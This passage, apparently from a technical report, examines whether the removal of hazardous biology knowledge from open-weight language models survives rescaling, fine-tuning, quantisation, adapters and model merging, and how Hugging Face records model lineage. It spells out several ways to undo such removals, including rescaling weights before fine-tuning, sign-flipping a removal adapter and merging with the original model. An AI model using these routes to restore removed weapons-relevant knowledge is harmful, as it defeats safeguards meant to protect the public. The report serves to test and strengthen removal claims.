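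The filters were also blunt, with the strict version discarding 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a final phase that favoured specialist text. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the standard WMDP biology test, so all their models are weaker than other open models of similar size. A more capable model might learn the missing material faster because it would know more of the related science.

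Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found in *DETER* that filtering was much easier to undo. They trained smaller models, with up to about 1 billion weights, after filtering out the most medical fifth of the training text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers from PubMed each filtered model needed to train on before it could predict unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Million tokens needed, by model size | 113M weights | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
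|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

For the largest filtered model, 100,000 tokens were enough, perhaps a couple of dozen journal articles. O'Brien and colleagues used about 3,000 times as much text. The results probably differ mostly because the two teams measured different things. A model can get better at predicting PubMed text by learning how medical papers are written, without learning many facts, whereas answering the WMDP questions requires specific facts. Medicine is also a broad subject that overlaps with the biology that Glarou and Jaggi kept, so their filtered models already had much of the background. Developers who base a removal claim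 on filtering should therefore state how they measured recovery, because the budget b in the formula for a removal claim can change by orders of magnitude with the test.

The last row of the table shows the method Glarou and Jaggi propose. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the discarded medical text, making the model worse at predicting it. At the largest size, this made relearning about twenty times harder, with almost no loss on general text and some loss in biology. The advantage grew with model size, while filtering alone became no harder to undo. However, they changed some settings for the largest model, and four sizes are weak evidence for predictions about a model a hundred times larger. Two million tokens is also still a small fine-tune.

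Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) make a more direct challenge in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, using the published models from the filtering study. They start from the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by a and then by b. The output is the same for a = 1 and b = 1 as for a = 10 and b = 0.1. In the second version, a given change to b has ten times the effect on the output, and each training step changes b by ten times as much, so one step on b moves the output a hundred times as far. An attacker can rescale a model this way before fine-tuning it, with no extra data or training, and alter how fast it learns.

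Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned each model three times on WMDP biology questions, for 293 updates each time, and scored it on both the training questions and held-out ones.

| Score after fine-tuning, in % | Questions used in training | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered model | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered model, rescaled first | 69.3 | 54.0 |

They conclude that the filtered models' resistance is only an artefact of how the weights are written down. Their results support the narrower claim that rescaling, which takes little compute and which O'Brien and colleagues had not tried, removed much of the filtered models' advantage, at least within this small budget. A model can improve on its training questions by memorising them, so the held-back questions are the better measure of knowledge. On those, rescaling closed about 60% of the gap. The remaining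 six points are uncertain because there were only three runs per model. The table also compares a rescaled filtered model with an unfiltered one that nobody had rescaled to learn faster, although an attacker could try that too.

Rosati and colleagues also construct a simple artificial model that contains no information about the removed task but learns it in a single step. How much a model knows is separate from how quickly it can learn, and filtering directly controls only the first. This is a serious problem for a claim about attackers, but it matters much less to the hospital, because rescaling doesn't give a model any knowledge of biology.

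Evidence from models in real use is harder to interpret. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) discusses Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences trained without certain viral genomes. Researchers fine-tuned it on the excluded genomes and improved some of its hazardous abilities. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the filtering's effect the fine-tuning reversed.

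### Quantised copies

Quantisation can undo an unlearning update by rounding it away, even though it doesn't train the model on any new data. Suppose a block of weights lies between −0.075 and 0.075. Four bits allow at most sixteen values, which are 0.01 apart if spaced evenly across that range. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0316, both numbers round to 0.035, so that weight is the same in 4-bit copies of the unlearned model U and the original model B.

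If the weights are spread evenly between the permitted values, an update of size d moves a fraction d/s of them to a different value, where s is the spacing between values. In this example that is 0.0004/0.01, or 4%, so the other 96% round to the same values they would have had without unlearning. At 8 bits the spacing falls to about 0.0006, and roughly two thirds of the weights change value. An 8-bit copy should therefore preserve a removal better than a 4-bit one.

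Part of the update survives even at 4 bits. The few weights that change move by a full 0.01, 25 times the intended amount, so the average shift stays the same but falls on a small and fairly arbitrary selection of weights. Whether that still blocks the knowledge depends on the model and the method, so it needs testing. In *Does Your LLM Truly Unlearn?* (2024), which Wang and colleagues cite, Zhang and others reported that quantisation could restore unlearned knowledge.

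Unlearning with larger updates would survive rounding better, since more weights would round to a new value. But larger updates usually do more damage to the model's other behaviour, so developers choose small ones. K-FADE is designed to disturb other behaviour as little as possible, so rounding could be especially likely to undo its removals.

Later work on durability has concentrated on fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested ILU only against further training, and McKinney and colleagues did the same with K-FADE. O'Brien and colleagues didn't include quantisation in their tampering tests. A good ILU score after fine-tuning is therefore no evidence that the removal persists in a 4-bit copy. Filtered models ought to be safer, because no version of them with the knowledge has weights close enough for rounding to reach, but this is only an inference.

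The missing test is to convert U to 4 bits and run the WMDP questions again, which would require no training and no hazardous text. Quantised copies are so common that a developer can be sure someone will make them. It would be reasonable to expect the developer of U to test the common formats before release, or to say in the removal claim that it doesn't cover them.

### From laboratory copies to published ones

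The unlearning experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the filtering experiments used models with 6.9 billion or fewer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is about 15 times as large. Glarou and Jaggi's results show that the gaps between methods can change greatly with model size even when their ranking stays the same, so a budget measured on a small model should not be used to support a claim about a large one.

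Most of the scores also come from multiple-choice questions, which are better evidence that knowledge has returned than that it is still gone. If a copy of U fine-tuned on arithmetic problems goes from 32% to 58%, knowledge has very probably returned, because those problems are unlikely to teach it virology or make it much better at guessing the answers. But a copy that stays at 32% might still explain a procedure if asked in another way.

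In all these experiments the researchers made the derivatives themselves, usually with one dataset and one round of training. Models on a hub have often been modified several times. One person may fine-tune U for conversation, a second may fine-tune the result on medical text, and a third may convert it to 4 bits. Each step might restore a little knowledge, too little to notice if that step were tested alone. A survey of published derivatives could measure the combined effect with the same WMDP questions, but the testers would first have to find U's derivatives, and not every uploader says what a model was made from.

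## What adapters and merges do to removed knowledge

Removed knowledge can return when a model is fine-tuned or when quantisation rounds its weights. Loading an adapter or averaging two models can also bring it back just by adding weights together, so the person who does this may not train anything. Whether the knowledge returns depends largely on which weights are combined.

### The same adapter on two bases

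Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. A LoRA adapter leaves each matrix W as it is and adds a correction when the model runs:

W_adapted = W + s · P · Q

If W has d rows and k columns, then P has d rows and r columns, and Q has r rows and k columns. Here r is the adapter's rank, often 16 or 32, and s sets the adapter's strength. (The two small matrices are usually called A and B, but B already stands for the original model in the running example.) If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, P and Q at rank 16 together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

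The unlearned model's weights are U = B + u, where B is the original model's weights and u is the change that unlearning made to them. The hobbyist's Victorian adapter adds a further change, a, so a user who loads it onto U runs B + u + a. The adapter also fits B, because both models have matrices of the same shape. A user who loads it onto B runs B + a, which writes like a Victorian novelist and has all the biology knowledge. The adapter hasn't restored that knowledge, because the user chose a base that never lost it.

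All of u stays in place when the adapter is applied to U. But the hobbyist trained the adapter on U, so the adapter's correction can partly undo the removal, as unrelated fine-tuning can.

People will also load adapters trained on B onto U. Such an adapter had no unlearning damage to repair during training, so it may disturb the removal less than an adapter trained on U. It may also do its own job less well, because it was trained to correct B's activations and U's are somewhat different. An adapter trained on virology papers will add some virology knowledge to either model. These expectations come from the arithmetic, so anyone who relies on a particular combination of adapter and model should test it.

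### Removal shipped as an adapter

Some unlearning methods put the removal itself in an adapter. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, insert a matrix R into several middle layers of a model, just after the feed-forward network, a part of each layer that seems to hold much of the factual knowledge. If h is that network's output, the model carries on with R·h instead of h. R starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and the original weights never move. Their method, UUE, then sets R in three steps:

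- Record h on texts that the model should still handle well, and find the directions in which these outputs hardly vary.
- For each text to forget, find the small change to h that would make the model more confident of the original answer.
- Choose R so that it pushes h towards the opposite of that reinforced output, using only the directions found in the first step. Ordinary text then passes through almost unchanged.

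UUE lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP biology score from 64.5% to 37.0%, and a version limited to rank 32 lowered it to 35.8%. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that both beat the earlier method RMU. But their run of RMU lowered the score only to 40.9%, whereas other teams have used RMU to lower the same model's score to about 30%, so the comparison probably makes UUE look better than it should.

They describe the adapters as detachable and note that removing one restores the layer's original computation. This suits a company that runs the model on its own servers and may want to reverse a removal. But if the company publishes the model, anyone who downloads the base without the adapter, or whose software ignores the adapter file, gets the biology knowledge it was meant to remove, even if they aren't trying to tamper with anything.

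In *LUNE*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach with an ordinary LoRA adapter. They train it on statements that contradict the target fact, such as "the capital of France is Lyon", and leave the base model unchanged so the developer can reuse it or go back to it. The adapter gives the model a wrong answer to produce, while the right one remains in the base weights. In McKinney and colleagues' terms, this is output suppression, and unloading the adapter ends it.

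When the adapter was the source of the knowledge, unloading it removes that knowledge instead. In *MAAT*, Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters to teach two small models a set of facts, then edited the adapters to make the models lose half of the facts and keep the rest. On Llama 3.2-3B, the edited adapter suppressed 77.4% of the target answers, and the model still gave 71.6% of the answers it was meant to keep. Unloading the adapter removes both halves, except for anything the model already knew from its original training. A company that fine-tunes on customers' records only through an adapter can therefore delete what the model learned from them by deleting the adapter. The developer of U can't do the same with the biology, because B learned it during its original training.

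A developer who removes knowledge with an adapter can ship a single model by adding s·P·Q to W once and saving the sum. The same works for UUE, because the feed-forward network ends with a matrix multiplication and the developer can multiply R into that last matrix. Users then can't accidentally load the model without the removal. If the developer ships the adapter separately, they should name both checkpoints, the base and the adapter, in the removal claim and state that the claim doesn't hold without the adapter.

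Someone can still deliberately reverse the removal after folding. The low-rank version of UUE shows that a change of rank 32 can remove about as much as an unrestricted one. Anyone who has the removal adapter can flip its sign to make an adapter that cancels the change exactly, without needing any text about weapons. The new adapter would have the same rank and take up only a few megabytes.

### Combinations that nobody published

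Common software for running models lets a user load several adapters at once and set the strength of each:

W + s₁·P₁·Q₁ + s₂·P₂·Q₂ + s₃·P₃·Q₃

Suppose a user combines B with a removal adapter, the Victorian adapter and an adapter trained on medical papers. Each adapter's publisher has, at best, tested it alone on one base. The combination exists only in the memory of the user's machine, so no hub hosts it and no model card describes it. If the removal adapter makes the medical answers worse, the user may reduce it to half strength. Even at fixed strengths, ten adapters allow 1,023 combinations, and no publisher can test them all.

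Users can also blend adapters into one file, and here "average" can mean two things. The average of two corrections is

½ · (P₁·Q₁ + P₂·Q₂)

A tool that averages the small matrices first and multiplies them afterwards produces something else:

¼ · (P₁·Q₁ + P₂·Q₂ + P₁·Q₂ + P₂·Q₁)

If P₁·Q₁ is the removal, half of it remains in the first case and a quarter in the second. The second case also introduces two products, P₁·Q₂ and P₂·Q₁, that nobody trained or tested. A user who reads only that the tool "averages adapters" can't tell which case applies.

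### The main merging rules

Merging tools combine whole models in much the same way. Let θ₁ to θₙ be the weights of n fine-tunes of the same base B, and let τᵢ = θᵢ − B be the task vector of each. Five rules are in wide use:

- Averaging takes the mean of each weight across the models: (θ₁ + … + θₙ)/n.
- Task arithmetic adds the task vectors to the base: B + λ·(τ₁ + … + τₙ), where λ is a number that the person merging chooses.
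- SLERP blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line: [sin((1−t)Ω)·θ₁ + sin(tΩ)·θ₂]/sin Ω. Here Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights, and t runs from 0 to 1.
- TIES sets the small entries of each task vector to zero, decides for each weight whether the positive or the negative changes are larger in total, and averages only the changes with the winning sign.
- DARE sets a random share p of each task vector's entries to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p, so that the expected total stays the same. It then adds the results to the base.

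All of them assume that the models have a recent common ancestor. Models trained separately from scratch arrange their internal parts differently, so blending them weight by weight generally produces a broken model. Even a common ancestor isn't always enough. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites a merge of CodeLlama with Llama-2-Chat that performed much worse than its parents, although both came from Llama 2.

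### How much of the unlearning update is left

In the running example, somebody merges U with a programming model. Call the programming model F = B + f, where f is the change made by fine-tuning B on code. An equal average is

½ · (B + u) + ½ · (B + f) = B + u/2 + f/2

When an unlearned model is averaged equally with F, a fine-tune that never had the unlearning update, the merged model keeps only half of that update. This happens even though F's maker added no biology knowledge and the person merging the models wanted none.

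Suppose the programming model came from U instead, so its weights are U + g = B + u + g. Averaging it with U gives B + u + g/2, which keeps all of u. The two programming models might be equally good at code and have nearly identical descriptions on the hub.

| Merge | Resulting weights | Share of u left |
|---|---|---|
| Average of U and a fine-tune of U | B + u + g/2 | All |
| Average of U and a fine-tune of B | B + u/2 + f/2 | Half |
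| Average of U and nine fine-tunes of B | B + u/10 + (f₁ + … + f₉)/10 | A tenth |
| Task arithmetic from B with λ = 1, using U and F | B + u + f | All |
| Task arithmetic from U with λ = 1, using F | U + (F − U) = B + f | None |

The last row shows an easy mistake. Someone who wants to add programming skill to U names U as the base and F as the fine-tune. But F descends from B, so the difference F − U equals f − u, which contains the removal in reverse. Adding this difference to U at full strength produces F.

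SLERP behaves almost like averaging here because two fine-tunes of one base usually have nearly the same weights, so the angle Ω between them is tiny. DARE keeps the expected amount of u but leaves it in a random subset of entries. If the drop rate p is 0.9, about nine tenths of the entries of u become zero and the rest are multiplied by ten.

TIES can erase the unlearning change at some weights and keep it at others. Suppose unlearning lowered a weight by 0.0004 and training on programming raised it by 0.003. TIES keeps the positive change, and nothing of the removal remains at that weight. At another weight, the programming change may be so small that TIES has already set it to zero. The unlearning change can then survive at full size, whereas plain averaging would have halved it. An unlearning update that is small everywhere will be discarded at most weights where the two changes conflict.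 Li and colleagues' method changes only three layers, so only conflicts in those layers affect its removal.

### Half the update is not half the removal

A model's behaviour doesn't change linearly with its weights, so a merge with half of u won't necessarily have half of the biology knowledge. U scores 29% on the WMDP biology questions and B scores 65%, but such a merge may not score 47%, the midpoint.

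To see why, suppose a model retrieves a fact through two weights in successive layers, and the strength of the answer is their product. In B both weights are 1, so the strength is 1. Unlearning reduces each weight to 0.2, and the strength falls to 0.04. Averaging the two models equally gives two weights of 0.6 and a strength of 0.36, which is below 0.52, the midpoint between the two models' strengths. If a correct answer requires a strength of 0.3, the merge still gives it, and the removal has failed completely for this fact. If it requires 0.4, the removal has survived completely. A real model contains many facts with different thresholds, so the merge's score could be close to either parent's.

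*ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in a competition to remove private and copyrighted-style text from OLMo-7B, an open model. The team trained two LoRA adapters with the same objective but different settings. One removed too much and the other too little, and the team merged them using TIES.

| | Adapter that removed too much | Adapter that removed too little | TIES merge |
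|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting the target texts and keeping the others | 0.968 | 0.659 | 0.939 |
| Success of an attack that guesses which texts were in the training data (ideal 0.5) | 0.022 | 0.818 | 0.501 |
| MMLU | 0.431 | 0.491 | 0.480 |
| Overall score | 0.481 | 0.504 | 0.806 |

The merge scores far better overall than either parent, partly because of how the scoring works. On each separate measurement, the merge falls between its parents. The attack score is best at a middle value, so merging two models that fail in opposite directions produces a good result.

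The plain linear merge is better evidence that a merge's weights can lie between those of its parents while its behaviour does not. Its overall score was 0.244. If each of its separate measurements had been between those of the parents, the overall score could not have fallen below about 0.38, so at least one measurement must have been outside the parents' range. With the same two adapters, DARE combined with a linear merge scored 0.440, and DARE combined with TIES scored 0.561. The share of entries that TIES kept also mattered, with 80% working better than 60% or 100%.

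These scores don't measure whether a merge brings back knowledge that one parent had lost, because both adapters had been through unlearning. On the organisers' unpublished data, the team's system scored 0.487 overall, and its attack score was about as poor as that of the adapter that removed too much. The merged model also answered some questions by endlessly repeating the digit 6. It scored 0.35 on 50 common-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France, while the original model scored 0.88. The experiment shows that a developer can't predict how much a merge will forget from its parents' scores, and that a good result on one dataset may not carry over to another.

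### What merges of public models suggest

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, imitated how hobbyists merge models from a model hub. For each of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights, they merged random selections of 2 to 12 from a set of 12 public fine-tunes and scored the results on 16 standard tests. Task arithmetic was the only method that reliably improved on the base model, usually by less than 1%. Merges made with TIES and Model Stock stayed very close to the base model in both scores and weights.

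Keeping a merge close to its base weakens a removal if that base is B. Hitit and colleagues ran TIES with λ = 0.1 and kept the largest tenth of each task vector's entries. In a merge of two models, each surviving entry counts for one twentieth of its original size, so merging U and F with these settings would give B with a trace of u. Model Stock averages the fine-tunes and then moves the result back towards the base, moving it further when the task vectors have less in common. By its formula, if two task vectors have a cosine of 0.1, only about 9% of u remains.

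Working out how much of u survives a merge requires the coefficients and the software's conventions as well as the method's name. With all coefficients at 1, as in Hitit and colleagues' settings, the formula for task arithmetic keeps all of u however many models are merged. Yet they also describe the method as in effect averaging the task vectors, which would leave only 1/n of u in a merge of n models.

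Someone who merges models is unlikely to learn from standard tests that removed knowledge has returned. Regained biology knowledge wouldn't lower any of the scores and might raise a few. MMLU, for example, includes virology questions, on which unlearned models do badly. If someone merged an unlearned model with a fine-tune of the original and the MMLU score went up, they would probably count the merge as a success.

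Yifei He and colleagues looked more directly at what merges keep from their base. They fine-tuned eight Llama and Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion weights, for five separate purposes: following instructions, mathematics, multilingual understanding, programming and safety. They then merged each model's five specialists using eight methods. They tested what general knowledge survived with tasks largely unrelated to the five purposes, including trivia, translation and questions about biomedical papers. The merges kept more of the base's knowledge than models trained on all five purposes together. Scaling the task vectors by small coefficients helped, and so did keeping only selected entries of the vectors. The random deletions in DARE preserved less knowledge.

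He and colleagues reasonably treat this as an advantage, since most people want a merged model to retain its base model's knowledge. But the methods cannot distinguish wanted knowledge from unwanted. If the formula starts from B, the features that preserve trivia and translation also preserve the biology. If it starts from U and all the other parents descend from U, those features preserve the removal instead.

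In the same study, the best merges of the larger models kept more than 90% of the specialists' performance, although each specialist supplied only part of the final change. A removal might survive dilution equally well, but that percentage includes whatever the base model could already do before fine-tuning. The base model still has the knowledge that a removal targets, so a fair measure for removals would be how much of the drop from 65% to 29% remains after merging.

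Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, came at the question from the other side. They asked whether mixing the original model back in would restore knowledge that had faded during later training. One test used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which Alibaba made by training Qwen2.5 further on large amounts of code. They blended the two models with

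θ = α · θ_original + (1 − α) · θ_coder

and compared the results question by question, with a correction for lucky guesses. The blend gained few correct answers over the Coder model and lost a moderate number. Even a small share of the original made it worse. The outcome was more severe for one version of OpenThinker, a model trained to reason at length, while another version improved slightly.

Harmon and colleagues' result shows that mixing in the original model doesn't always restore lost knowledge, but it is only weak evidence that averaging U and B would fail to bring the biology back. They suspect that their models had drifted too far from the originals for blending to work well. Unlearning moves the weights only slightly, so a blend of U and B is much more likely to be a model that works properly. They also point out that some apparent forgetting may be a failure to produce the answer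 rather than a loss of the fact. The Coder model, for example, sometimes replied to a question about American presidents with code, and blending can't restore a fact that was never lost.

### Merging in order to remove knowledge

Some researchers use merging as part of the removal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*, worked on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They wanted it to stop recognising one narrow group of images, such as marmosets, but still recognise other monkeys. Unlearning damaged the model's general ability, so they first trained it on images it should keep and then blended it with the original:

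θ = α · θ_unlearned + (1 − α) · θ_original

In the notation of the running example, this is B + α·u. They diluted the removal deliberately and report that the complete procedure still removes the target group. A removal can therefore survive the loss of part of its update, at least in an image model. But they controlled α and could test the target images afterwards. They chose α only by accuracy on images that the model should recognise, and that rule alone would not exclude a blend that had recovered the marmosets. Somebody who merges U with F runs a similar risk if they choose the proportions by programming score.

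Subtraction can be exact under stricter conditions. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, fine-tune a base separately on each person's or client's data and add up the task vectors:

M = B + τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ

If client 2 asks for deletion, the company computes M − τ₂. The result is exactly the model it would have built without client 2, so no trace of client 2's fine-tuning remains. The company doesn't need to store every task vector, because it can repeat the fine-tuning for client 2 and subtract the resulting vector. This requires the client's data and the same software, hardware and random choices as the original fine-tuning. With 500 sets of tweets, this took about 250 times less computation than retraining on all the remaining data.

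Simple addition lost accuracy as the number of models grew, and Kuo and colleagues merged as many as 2,500. To address this, they decide at random, before any training, whether each weight may only rise or only fall, so no two clients' changes can conflict. TIES resolves the same conflicts after training, by comparing all the models, so removing client 2 can change which sign is used and therefore what the merge keeps from the other clients. Subtracting τ₂ then no longer gives an exact deletion.

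The method works only for data that entered through a separate task vector. If one parent of a merge turns out to have been fine-tuned on somebody's medical records, the person who made the merge may be able to remove that parent cleanly. The biology in B has no such vector because it was learned in the original training together with everything else. The update u is an attempt to build one afterwards, but it is not guaranteed to be complete.

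### Checking a merge and repairing it

The arithmetic gives good reason to worry that an equal average of U and F will restore the removed biology knowledge, but the experiments on CLIP and OLMo show that it may or may not. Until someone has tested the merge, it is safer to assume that the knowledge has returned.

The developer of U could reduce this guesswork by running the WMDP questions on a series of blends B + α·u, with α falling from 1 in steps of 0.1. They have both B and U, even if they never published B, and the test takes little compute because it requires no training. If the score stays near 29% down to α = 0.6 and then climbs, the developer can say that the removal survives losing 40% of the update. If it climbs at 0.9, people who merge models should know that too. The test can show that merging is dangerous for a particular removal, but it can't show that a particular merge is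 safe, because it leaves out f, which can interfere with the removal in its own way.

When B and U are both public, the person merging can also add back the missing half of the update:

(B + u/2 + f/2) + u/2 = B + u + f/2

This restores the whole update in the weights but, as with fine-tuned models, may not restore its whole effect, so the merge still needs testing. Choosing a programming model that descends from U would be simpler, if a good one exists.

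Filtering avoids most of this trouble because a filtered model has no unfiltered parent that anyone could average it with. It can still be merged with its own fine-tunes, though, and one of them may have learned virology from papers that somebody supplied. Any virology knowledge that fine-tune brings to the merge is new, rather than the result of diluting a removal.

When someone merges an unlearned model, the choice of parents mostly determines how much of the removal survives, and they can only choose well if they know where each parent came from. The programming models B + f and B + u + g may look the same on a hub. If their uploaders list both simply as fine-tunes of the same model family, even a careful person can lose half of the removal without any sign of it.

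## How a model's descent is recorded and checked

Somebody who wants to merge U with a programming model can keep the whole removal by choosing one fine-tuned from U rather than from B, but they first need to know which model each candidate was fine-tuned from. They can read the declared lineage, the uploader's account of where the model came from, which is quick to read but may be missing or wrong. They can also compare the weights to find the detected lineage. This doesn't depend on the uploader's honesty, but it gives only a statistical answer.

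### What uploaders declare

Model cards on Hugging Face begin with structured metadata. According to Hugging Face's documentation, *Model Cards*, uploaders use the base_model field to name the model or models they started from. The hub classifies the new model as a fine-tune, adapter, quantised copy or merge of its parents, and infers which one applies unless the uploader specifies it. For a merge, the uploader lists two or more parents. Hugging Face also advises people who upload quantised copies to link them to the parent in this field and to document any difference in performance.

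The parent's name then appears on the child's page, and visitors can search for every model that declares a given base. The developer of U could therefore list U's declared derivatives in seconds and test the popular ones on the WMDP questions.

A correct entry can still leave out information that a builder needs. The person who merged U with the programming model F would list both, but that entry doesn't show whether F came from B or from U. To find out, a reader has to open F's card, which helps only if its uploader filled in the field too. The field also holds only a repository name, such as HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta, and no file hash. If U's developer later replaced the weights in U's repository, the cards of models built from U would stay the same and no longer identify the file those models came from.

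### Whether the metadata can carry a removal claim

Hugging Face documents no field for removal claims. Parts of one would fit into fields that exist for other purposes.

| Part of a removal claim | Nearest place in a model card |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Name of the repository, without a file hash |
| Knowledge removed | Free text, or a tag that the uploader invents |
| Test and score | Evaluation results, with a dataset, a metric, a value and a source |
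| Score that counts as absence | Free text |
| Modifications and budget | Free text |

All of this would appear on U's page. The documentation describes no way for a child model's page to display its parent's test results or tags, so someone who finds the Victorian adapter has to follow the link to U to learn that a removal claim exists.

Withdrawing a claim is harder still. If the developer discovers that the removal in U never worked, they can rewrite U's card and fill in the new_version field, which puts a link to the corrected model on U's page. People who use U's derivatives see neither change unless they go back to that page. The hub already records which models declare U as their base, so it could show a notice on each of them. It already shows a warning in front of models that their uploaders tag as not suitable for all audiences. But the notice would reach only derivatives whose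 uploaders had named U.

### How documentation changes from parent to child

Licences give some idea of how well a removal claim would be passed from parent to child models, because a licence is also a statement about the parent that people who build on it are supposed to take into account. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) downloaded the metadata of 1.86 million models from Hugging Face and then fetched the model cards. They assembled family trees by following the metadata tags that link each child to its declared parent.

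The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models over five generations. The base model has 18 direct children, of which five are fine-tunes and the rest are quantised copies. The remaining 128 models all descend from two of the fine-tunes. If the uploader of either one had left the field blank, all of that model's descendants would have dropped out of the tree, even if later uploaders had filled in theirs.

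The licence changed in 14.98% (about 48,000) of the 320,065 parent-child links where both models declare one. Laufer and colleagues ordered the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes run from a higher licence to a lower one, with restrictive and commercial licences near the top and permissive ones further down. Google's Gemma licence, which comes first, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. But when a child of a Gemma model has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such terms.

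Some of these changes are lawful, because a permissive licence may let a child model use stricter terms, and others may be careless mistakes in selecting a licence. Licences have their own field on the hub and sometimes the threat of a lawsuit behind them. A removal claim has neither, so it would probably get lost more often than a licence does.

A parent's card is also, on average, about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards labelled as automatically generated. Fine-tuning software often writes a card from a template, which is unlikely to include the parent's paragraph about missing virology knowledge. Laufer and colleagues also found that two fine-tunes of the same parent have more similar metadata than either has to the parent. They tend to depart from the parent's documentation in the same way, so a reader can't count on one child's card to include what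 another's leaves out.

People can fill in some of the missing records of descent by hand. Longpre and colleagues paid annotators to record, among other things, what models were derived from, because the hub's metadata often omits it. The annotators covered 2,875 models, about 0.15% of those on the hub, but these accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Checking the parentage of the most popular models is therefore manageable and would protect a large share of users. It would do little to help find an obscure merge that somebody built to recover the removed biology knowledge.

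### How many models name no parent

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) states that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face document no parent. It credits this measurement to the Model Atlas project, which maps each model as a point and each change of weights as an arrow. The project's paper, *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025), gives figures that don't quite agree. It puts the unknown part of the map at over 60%, mainly because uploaders don't name parents. Elsewhere it reports that over 60% of models have no documentation at all, over 50% have no model card, and under 30% name a parent.

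The atlas paper's documentation figure seems to come from a 2024 paper that it cites. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen) found that over 60% of models on the hub lacked information about their heritage. The hub then had about one million models, and by July 2026 it had nearly three million. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of models, which contradicts the claim that most models have no documentation. Most models could still lack a declared parent, because a card can exist without naming one, and some models were trained from scratch and have no parent to name. It is safe to conclude that most models on the hub declare no parent, but the 60% figure is too old to quote as a current measurement.

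A declared parent can also be missing from the hub. Of the 33,870 parent models that the atlas project identified, 1,612 were no longer there. Deleting one version of Stable Diffusion broke 3,038 references. A developer who deletes U after a failed knowledge removal would also delete the page where people could have read about the failure. It would be better to take down only the weights and leave the page up with a warning.

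Documentation seems to work when software writes it as the model is created. Horwitz and colleagues found that the parents of many merges are known because a few popular merging tools automatically list them in the model card. This suggests a more hopeful view than their own, which is that forcing people to document their models is "doomed to fail", like asking programmers to document their code. Automatic documentation can't help with the models already on the hub, though.

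### Clues in the configuration file

A language model usually comes with a small configuration file that specifies the number and size of its layers. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues used these files to fill gaps in the metadata of 317,133 language models (*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, 2026). More than half of the entries for licences and method of derivation were empty.

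Making a derivative tends to change which settings the file contains. Quantising adds settings for the lower precision, and many derivatives lose general text-generation settings, such as temperature. Ajibode and colleagues trained classifiers to guess the missing entries from these patterns and the tags on the hub. This raised the number of family chains they could trace by method of derivation from 31,795 to 131,788. Fine-tuning was the method that uploaders most often failed to record.

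The file sometimes includes the parent's name as well. For example, the one that Ajibode and colleagues reproduce for a model called rockchatbot names Microsoft's DialoGPT-small. Their classifiers ignore such values and use only the names of the settings.

This is little help with a removal claim. Unlearning changes the weights but not the architecture, so B and U can have identical configuration files. A classifier may correctly guess that a model is a fine-tune, but it can't recover a removal claim that the uploader left out.

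### Finding relatives by their weights

Two models trained separately from scratch have unrelated weights, even if they have the same architecture and behave alike. A fine-tune stays close to the model it came from. The simplest test of descent is therefore the distance between two sets of weights:

D(i, j) = ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

In an experiment with 21 image models, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen found a correlation of 0.99 between the distance separating two models' weights and the number of steps between them in the family tree. Adapters leave an even clearer trace. If the Victorian adapter had rank 16 and the hobbyist had merged it into U, subtracting U's weights from the result would leave matrices of rank 16 at most, which would be very unlikely if the two models were unrelated.

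Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model is the parent. For that they used kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of weights contains:

k = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Here μ is the average weight and E means the average over all weights in a layer. In their experiments, kurtosis rose during general training and fell during fine-tuning, so of two related fine-tunes, the one with higher kurtosis is probably the ancestor. They recovered 94% of the links among 105 fully fine-tuned image models by using both measures.

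The same method did much worse on models from the hub, finding between 19% and 51% of the parents in three families. Horwitz and colleagues improved on this with rules learned from documented models. In 99.73% of documented pairs, the parent was uploaded before the child, so they used upload dates instead of kurtosis. They also assumed that quantised copies have no children, which was true of 99.41% of them. Accuracy rose to 79% for a Qwen family, 80% for a Llama family and 85% for a Stable Diffusion family. They scored these results against the relations that uploaders had declared, which can be wrong.

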